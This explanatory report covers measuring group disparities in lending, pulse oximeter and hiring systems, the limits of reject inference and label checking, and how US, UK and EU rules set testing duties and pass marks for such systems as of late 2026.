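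Groups can stay equal on one measure while everyone is worse off. When the lender's records wrongly listed creditworthy people in the disadvantaged group as bad risks, the thresholds rose for both groups, so the lender approved too few people overall. Experiments on three datasets mostly agreed with the theory. On US credit scores, the gap in false alarm rates between the groups grew from less than 1 percentage point to about 4. The main exception was a German credit dataset, in which detection rates stayed equal even though the theory predicted they generally wouldn't. This was partly because the dataset contained few bad risks in the advantaged group.

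### Borrowers who never got a loan

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. If it refuses someone who would have repaid, nothing corrects the mistake. Liao and Naghizadeh call this problem censored feedback. An auditor can therefore calculate what share of each group's borrowers defaulted, but not what share of each group's creditworthy applicants the lender refused.

The same problem affects tests before release. A lender usually tests a new model on people its old process approved. If the old process approved only the strongest applicants from one group, the new model can look accurate for that group because the harder cases aren't in the data. As in the earlier simulations of selection bias, the lender can't detect this from the test data alone.

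Reject inference means estimating how refused applicants would have behaved. The simplest version assumes that they would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same recorded characteristics. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have the same income and credit history. A loan officer approves 60 in each group, and 54 of the 60 repay. Under this assumption, 90% of the 40 refused applicants in each group, or 36, would also have repaid. The officer appears to have refused 36 of 90 creditworthy applicants in each group, or 40%.

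But suppose the officer refused people in group A for a good reason that isn't in the records, such as an expected job loss, and only 20 of the 40 would have repaid. In group B the officer refused people arbitrarily, and 36 would have repaid. The true rates are 20/74, or 27%, for group A and 40% for group B. Reject inference shows no gap between the groups, but the true gap is 13 percentage points.

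If the earlier decisions followed a fixed formula, unrecorded information can't have influenced them. But applicants with the same record will all have received the same decision, so the auditor can't compare refused applicants with approved ones who had the same record, and must extrapolate from people with better records.

Credit files can show whether refused applicants repaid a loan from another lender, although those who got one were probably better risks than those who didn't. The most reliable method is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the lender would normally refuse. This costs money, and some of those borrowers will end up with debts they can't pay, so the loans should be small.

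### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, shines red and infrared light through it, and estimates the oxygen level in the blood from how much of each gets through. Doctors can check the reading against a blood sample from an artery. Sjoding and colleagues compared the two methods in 2020, and *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, gives their main result: among patients with oximeter readings of 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients. Doctors might send some of these patients home without the oxygen they need.

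Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five inexpensive oximeter models that England's health service had given people to use at home during the covid pandemic. They collected 11,018 oximeter readings, each paired with a blood test, from 903 patients in intensive care. They measured the colour of each patient's hand with an instrument, whereas many earlier studies had used ethnicity as a stand-in for skin tone.

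The oximeters' readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a typical patient with dark skin than for one with light skin at the same true oxygen level. The effect on missed cases was much larger. Official advice was to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or less. Among patients whose true level was 92% or less, readings were above 94% between 1.2% and 26.9% of the time for those with lighter skin and between 7.6% and 62.2% of the time for those with darker skin, depending on the oximeter model.

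A small shift can have this effect because many readings are close to the threshold. Suppose that, for patients with a true level of 92%, readings average 93% with a standard deviation of 2 points. About 31% of the readings will be above 94%. If darker skin raises every reading by 1.5 points, that share rises to about 60%.

The same shift made false alarms less common in darker-skinned patients. A different threshold for these patients would therefore reduce misses but increase false alarms. It probably wouldn't remove the whole disadvantage, because the oximeters also tended to be worse at distinguishing low from normal oxygen in these patients.

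The patients were critically ill, and poor circulation can make the skin tone error worse, so the gap may be smaller at home. Two earlier hospital studies of about 400 people each had conflicting results on whether skin tone mattered, but both used subjective measures of it. In *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) attribute the error to how melanin, the skin's pigment, interacts with light sources that emit a mixture of wavelengths. Using a mathematical model based on published results, they calculate that single-wavelength sources could minimise the error, but they did not test a new device.

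An oximeter's error can affect both the inputs and the outcome labels in an audit of an AI system. Suppose a model uses oximeter readings to predict which patients have dangerously low oxygen, and the hospital's records define a true case by a later oximeter reading. A patient whose readings are falsely high gets a low score and is never recorded as a case. The records therefore omit the same cases the model missed, and its measured miss rate can be close to zero for the group on which it performs worst. Only a separate measurement, such as the blood test, would reveal the problem.

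### US testing guidance for oximeters

In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that manufacturers test oximeters on at least 10 people, including at least two with dark skin, according to Healthcare Dive. Few manufacturers reported doing so. Sleep Review describes a search of the FDA's clearance summaries for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of the terms, up from 4.1% before the guidance. Some manufacturers may have tested a range of skin tones without mentioning it, but hospital staff couldn't tell that from the summaries.

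The FDA's proposed replacement, the draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends at least 150 participants, with at least a quarter in each of three skin tone groups. Testers would judge skin tone by a colour chart and measure it with an instrument. The draft limits how much a device's average error can vary with skin tone, but Martin and colleagues consider the limit too loose. The limit would allow a variation of 1.5 percentage points across a wide range of skin tones, about as large as the worst they found.

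They also criticise the current international standard, which requires testing on only 10 people, has no requirement on skin tone and uses overall error to assess a device. All five oximeters they tested read too low when oxygen was high. Darker skin raised those readings, making them more accurate, which offset the larger errors at low oxygen. Overall error therefore did not vary consistently with skin tone, even though the miss rates differed greatly.

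*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* compared the old and new rules by testing 34 oximeters on healthy adults. The international standard was met by 28, and the FDA's stricter 2013 accuracy limit by 22. The expected new international standard, which adds a limit on skin tone bias, would be met by 21. Most of the fall from 28 to 21 may therefore come from stricter accuracy requirements rather than the limit on bias.

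The FDA's draft is not in force. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has put the final version on its second-tier list for fiscal year 2027, which means it will publish it if resources permit. Even then, the recommendations won't be binding.

### Checking the labels

The most direct remedy for wrong labels is to have experts check a random sample from each group without seeing the model's output. The sample must include people the model cleared, because they include the cases that both the model and the records missed. In the earlier hospital example, the model correctly cleared 855 patients in each group, according to the records. If doctors re-examine 200 of the 855 in one group and find three who needed care, the best estimate is about 13 unrecorded cases among the 855, but the true number could plausibly be from 3 to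 37.

Adebayo and colleagues developed a method that estimates how much changing each training label would affect a group's results, so that reviewers can check the most influential ones first. The method was 10% to 40% better than alternatives at finding labels whose correction improved those results. It is useful for repairing a model, but the labels it selects aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common errors are.

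Labels can accurately record the wrong outcome, and checking them for errors won't reveal this. An auditor can look for the problem by using several outcome measures, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with costs, diagnoses and blood tests. Diagnoses may miss illnesses in patients who rarely see a doctor. Blood test results don't depend on a doctor's judgment, but they exist only for patients who had a test ordered. If the gap between groups changes greatly from one measure to another, the auditor should publish each result instead of combining them.

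When better labels aren't available, an auditor can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how wrong the records would have to be to change the conclusion. Kusner and Loftus recommend simulating the worst case for a bias that nobody can observe, in an article included in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. In the hospital example, the model missed 5 of the 100 recorded cases in group A and 15 of the 100 in group B. The table shows the effect of adding 12 unrecorded cases that the model also missed.

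| Unrecorded cases | Miss rate, A | Miss rate, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
| 12 in group A | 15% | 15% | 0 points |
| 12 in group B | 5% | 24% | 19 points |
| 12 in each group | 15% | 24% | 9 points |

Twelve patients are 1.4% of those the model appeared to clear correctly in group A, so a few errors could eliminate the gap, but only if they were all in group A. If the hospital has reason to think its records are worse for group B, the true gap is probably larger than the measured one.

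The same method can test the assumption behind reject inference. In the lending example, suppose the auditor believes that between 50% and 90% of the refused applicants in each group would have repaid. The share of creditworthy applicants who were refused is then between 27% and 40% in each group, so the gap could be as large as 13 percentage points in either direction. The auditor should report that range of gaps instead of the zero gap that reject inference gives.

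## Legal duties and pass marks

Once an auditor has measured a gap and its uncertainty, somebody has to decide whether to use the system. Laws can affect that decision in four ways:

- A duty to test makes a company measure results by group.
- A duty to publish makes it show those results to the public.
- A pass mark defines which results are good enough.
- A power to refuse deployment lets a regulator keep a system out of use because of its results.

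A law can contain one of these without the others. For example, it can require a test but still allow the company to use a system that did very badly. The table shows the legal position in December 2026.

| Regime | Duty to test by demographic group | Duty to publish | Pass mark | Power to refuse deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, hiring software | Yes, by sex and by race or ethnicity | Yes, a summary | None | None based on results |
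| US federal credit rules (Regulation B) | None | None | None | None |
| Britain, self-driving vehicles (draft principles) | None | An annual government report on the whole fleet | As safe as a "careful and competent" driver, with no number | Yes |
| US medical devices | Recommended | Partial | Mostly case by case | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (duties not yet in force) | Yes, in general terms | Partial | "Appropriate" accuracy, with no number | Yes, though often only after release |

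### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion. Their main duties, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), are to have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the latest results on a website, and tell candidates about the tool. They can't use a tool that hasn't been audited in the past year, so the first audit has to come before use.

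The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If a tool gives scores, the city's rules require the auditor to count the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a larger gap in interview rates. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores, and group B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower than group A's. The impact ratio at the median is 0.85, but if the employer interviews only the top 10%, the ratio is 0.70.

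Employers also use the same tool in different ways. Bommasani and colleagues note that pymetrics, the hiring-game company, showed some clients applicants sorted into three or five tiers instead of two. An audit of the two-tier version would not measure how those clients' own cut-offs affect each group.

The testing that the law requires doesn't cover age, disability, or whether a tool picks people who can do the job. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer that gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight can therefore conclude that it has no duty to test.

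Local Law 144 also has no pass mark. Under this law, an employer can keep using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.3 if it publishes the figure. Other discrimination laws still apply, and the published ratio could help someone sue, so an employer with bad results has a reason to decide that Local Law 144 doesn't cover its tool.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law has therefore produced little public information, but these counts don't give a compliance rate, because employers judge for themselves whether the law applies and don't have to tell anyone what they decided. A missing report could mean that an employer broke the law, used no such tool, or used one outside the law's definition.

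The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same material. Nobody has ruled on these, and one company could account for several, but such a large difference suggests that the city's review was superficial.

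Enforcement also depended on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them, so few can complain.

The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints better, train staff and write down its procedures, and said it would interview companies and ask them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. It can fine a company up to $1,500 per violation per day. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but employers could still use tools that performed badly in those audits.

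### Lending without the federal effects test

Until July 2026, Regulation B allowed disparate-impact liability, also called the "effects test". A lender could break the law with a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if it didn't intend to. The lender had a defence if the practice met a legitimate business need that no less unequal practice could reasonably meet as well. The risk of liability gave lenders a reason to audit their models by race, though Regulation B never required it.

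CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22 and effective July 21, removed the effects test, also known as disparate impact. Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for such a test. A neutral criterion can still be illegal if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. According to *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable, the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement.

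The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids only discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under statutes that refer to the effects of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which bans acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The CFPB says that "on the basis of" doesn't refer to effects, and that the old rule relied solely on congressional reports. Opponents answer that the Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Griggs*, the case about the diploma requirement, which established disparate-impact claims in employment law. They add that Congress knew of that decision when it passed the credit law.

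The Supreme Court has never decided the question for credit. Commenters on the rule noted that one federal appeals court has held that the Act allows such claims, and that two others have assumed it does without deciding. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so a judge could reject the CFPB's interpretation even if the rule stays in place.

*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the consumer advocacy group NCLC, explains that the Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans, and that it allows disparate-impact claims, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015. The US housing department, HUD (2026), has proposed removing its own disparate-impact regulations, but it can't repeal the Act or overturn the court's decision.

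For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, whether unequal effects are illegal now depends largely on the state. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that such effects may violate state law. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance that civil rights protections in lending and employment remain enforceable (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). A lender that operates nationally therefore still has a reason to test its models. One anonymous commenter on the rule predicted that banks' compliance programmes would change little because states and private plaintiffs could still sue. That prediction is less convincing for a lender that makes only car loans in a state with no law against unequal effects.

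Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, arguing that the rule conflicts with the Act and that the CFPB didn't respond properly to comments, most of which opposed the change. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on October 29, according to a press release from their lawyers (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Neither court appears to have ruled yet, and the rule remains in force. NCLC notes that the National Fair Housing Alliance didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime.

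### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Under the effects test, the question was whether the lender could have met its business need in a less unequal way. A lender can check this for a lending model by building alternative models and comparing them. This can work because models with similar overall accuracy often reject different applicants.

A developer can create alternatives by dropping features that add little accuracy but differ greatly between groups, by changing the training settings, or by adding a penalty for inequality to the quantity that the model minimises:

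loss = prediction error + λ × (gap in approval rates)

If λ is zero, training minimizes only prediction error. Raising λ narrows the gap but eventually makes the predictions worse. The developer needs each applicant's race, or an estimate of it, to calculate the gap during training, but the finished model doesn't use race as an input.

Suppose a search produces these three models, and the lender tests each on past borrowers.

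| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Impact ratio | Borrowers who default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 45% | 0.75 | 4.0% |
| Two features removed | 60% | 51% | 0.85 | 4.1% |
| Large penalty for inequality | 60% | 57% | 0.95 | 5.0% |

The second model would lead to 10 more defaults per 10,000 loans, a difference that a test on 10,000 loans couldn't reliably distinguish from chance. The lender would struggle to argue that its business needs the original. The third model would lead to 100 more defaults, and the lender could reasonably say that this model doesn't meet the need as well. The main dispute about such searches is how much accuracy a lender should have to give up in cases between these two, and the old regulation's phrase "as well" didn't specify an amount.

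A higher impact ratio alone doesn't show that an alternative model is better for the people it approves. The lender should also check whether the additional Black borrowers can repay, which is difficult because it has no repayment records for people it refused. Picking the best of several hundred models also inflates the chosen model's ratio, so the lender should make the final comparison on data it didn't use in the search.

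The new rule may make lenders more nervous about searching for less discriminatory models. A model that gives the same score to two applicants with identical files doesn't treat them differently by race. But if the training penalty for group differences is large, training can favour features mainly because they track race, and someone could argue that the lender designed a proxy to advantage one group. Removing a feature that adds almost nothing to accuracy seems much easier to defend.

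### Liability for unintended disparities

Supporters of liability without proof of intent argue that intent is hard to prove, especially when an automated model makes the decision. A developer may not know that some combination of features closely tracks race, so a law that bans only intentional discrimination might not cover the resulting refusals. The business-need defence also limits liability to disparities that a lender could reasonably have avoided. Opponents of the new rule added that credit, unlike hiring, isn't zero-sum, because approving one more creditworthy borrower doesn't usually mean refusing another.

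The CFPB argues that liability pushes lenders to consider race when they design their policies, which is what the Act was meant to stop. It also fears that lenders will avoid cheaper or more innovative methods because they can't predict the effect on each group. Opponents replied that the bureau gave no examples of lenders considering race for this reason. Training a model with a penalty for inequality between groups is arguably such an example. Whether it is objectionable depends on whether you think using race to choose between models is the same as using it to judge an applicant.

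Industry commenters complained that examiners measured disparities inconsistently, and one cited the CFPB's allegations against car lenders. The complaint has merit because estimates of race from names and addresses can overstate or understate a gap. This is a good reason to demand better measurement before penalising anyone, but a weaker reason to ignore disparities that auditors can measure well, such as those in mortgage records with self-reported race.

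One trade group said lenders already have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy people. A lender does lose money by refusing someone who would have repaid, but it never finds out, so the mistake can persist for years. Another commenter saw no clear empirical evidence that liability improves access to credit. That matters to whether the policy works, although the CFPB holds that policy can't override the law.

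A ban that covers only intentional discrimination also changes the incentive to audit. If a lender tests its model, finds a large gap and does nothing, it has created evidence that somebody could use against it, which it could have avoided by not testing. Commenters pointed out that Congress amended the Act in 1996 to encourage lenders to test themselves and correct what they find. The amendment's protection for self-testing becomes more important if lenders no longer fear liability for the gap itself.

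### Self-driving vehicles in Britain

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving vehicle needs government authorisation before it can use British roads without a human monitoring it. The transport secretary must consider a statement of safety principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The government published a draft of that statement for consultation in June 2026, in *Automated vehicles* (2026).

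Three of the ten draft principles bear on differences between groups:

- Principle 6 asks vehicles to improve road safety for everyone, and to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".
- Principle 7 asks them to interact safely with all road users, including children, older adults and disabled people.
- Principle 10 asks for representative data in comparisons with human drivers. It refers to locations, circumstances and drivers, not to the people in front of the car.

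None of them requires a manufacturer to provide results by age, sex or skin tone. The consultation's discussion of fairness uses cyclists and pedestrians as its examples of groups, so a company could read principle 6 as referring only to types of road user. But nobody can show that a vehicle doesn't put children at disproportionate risk without testing how it responds to children.

The consultation cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, that found its taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did. If children made up 10% of the injured pedestrians in the human-driver comparison, that average could combine a 95% fall for adults with a 65% fall for children.

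The draft sets the pass mark at the safety of a careful and competent human driver, which the government considers higher than that of an average driver. It has no numerical target because, according to the government, early deployments will be too small to give statistically significant collision rates, fair benchmarks are hard to set, and collision figures arrive after the authorisation decision. These are good reasons not to require collision rates by group, since each group's figures would be even sparser. But they don't apply to track tests with child and adult dummies, which a manufacturer can repeat as often as it likes before applying for authorisation.

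### Medical devices and the EU's AI Act

In the United States, many medical devices need the FDA's permission before they go on sale, so the agency can refuse a device if the evidence for it is inadequate. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers report performance for relevant subgroups, such as those based on sex, age, race and ethnicity, and tell users about a device's known limitations. The guidance is not binding, but a company that ignores it risks questions from the agency and delay.

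The FDA has no general limit on gaps in performance between groups. It usually compares a new device with one already on the market or weighs its benefits against its risks. The draft limit on how much pulse oximeters' errors can vary with skin tone is unusually specific. The agency publishes summaries of its decisions, but those for oximeters often don't mention skin tone or race. Some hospital software never reaches the FDA because it isn't legally a medical device. This probably includes many tools for administrative tasks, such as predicting costs.

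The EU's AI Act classes many uses of AI in hiring, credit scoring and medicine as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers to check their training and test data for biases that could affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps to prevent and reduce those biases. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The technical documentation must include accuracy for the specific groups the developer intends the system to be used on, but the instructions for customers need to give performance by group only "when appropriate".

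The Act also addresses the shortage of group labels by letting developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They have to show that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period. But this permission doesn't oblige anyone to tell a developer their ethnicity.

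For hiring and credit scoring, developers generally check their own compliance. Authorities can later order them to correct a system or withdraw it. Many medical devices need approval from an outside certification body before sale. The Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

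### Comparing possible pass marks

Since these laws mostly avoid numbers, an institution usually has to set its own pass mark. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example currently relies on nurses to decide who needs follow-up care. They miss 12% of the true cases in group A and 18% in group B. The hospital could replace them with the original model or one of three others, and it considers three pass marks:

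- a ratio, under which the worse-served group's miss rate can be at most 1.25 times the other's;
- an absolute floor, under which the system must find at least 88% of the true cases in every group, so no miss rate can exceed 12%;
- no group worse off than under current practice.

| Option | Miss rate, A | Miss rate, B | Ratio | Floor | No worse than now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses (current practice) | 12% | 18% | Fails (1.5) | Fails | – |
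| Original model | 5% | 15% | Fails (3.0) | Fails | Passes |
| Original model, made worse for A | 15% | 15% | Passes (1.0) | Fails | Fails |
| Retrained model | 6% | 10% | Fails (1.7) | Passes | Passes |
| Mediocre model | 12% | 12% | Passes (1.0) | Passes | Passes |

The third row illustrates the objection that a developer can close a gap by making the better-served group worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. For every 100 true cases in group A, ten more patients go without care, and nobody in group B benefits. A developer could do this unintentionally by training a model with a large penalty for inequality.

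The objection has less force in hiring. If an employer has a fixed number of jobs, selecting fewer people from one group leaves more places for others, so narrowing the gap helps somebody. A ratio is therefore a more sensible pass mark for selecting job applicants than for detecting disease. But even in hiring, meeting the four-fifths ratio doesn't make a tool lawful.

An absolute floor prevents levelling down below a chosen standard. The standard is hard to choose, and should ideally be based on the harm that a missed case does. A floor can also lead to more missed cases. If the original model were the only one available, the hospital would have to reject it for falling below the floor and keep the nurses, who, compared with the model, miss seven more of every 100 true cases in group A and three more in group B.

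Comparing the model with current practice avoids that mistake, but it can preserve an existing inequality or allow a larger one. The original model passes even though the ratio between the groups' miss rates doubles from 1.5 to 3. The comparison also requires the hospital to measure the nurses' miss rates by group, preferably on the same patients, and many institutions have never measured how well their existing process works for each group.

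Only the mediocre model passes all three tests, but the retrained model is better for both groups. The hospital should therefore not stop at the first system that passes. Under a reasonable rule, a system would have to meet the floor and pass the comparison with current practice, and the hospital would choose the least harmful system that qualified. The developer would also have to show that it had looked for a way to narrow the remaining gap without making either group worse off. Under this rule, the hospital would choose the retrained model.

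If no model met the floor but one performed better than current practice for every group, the hospital could approve that model for a limited period while the developer improved it. The hospital would need to set the deadline and the required improvement in advance, because a temporary approval without either can easily become permanent.

The rule also has to specify how certain the hospital must be that the miss rate is below the 12% limit. If the hospital measures a 10% miss rate in only 100 true cases from group B, the true rate could still be well above 12%. If the true rate is 10%, the hospital would need roughly 1,400 true cases from group B for an 80% chance of confirming that it is below 12%. For group A, with a true rate of 6%, about 100 would be enough. A hospital that can't collect 1,400 cases could share data with others, or approve the model temporarily and count its misses by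 following up the patients it clears.
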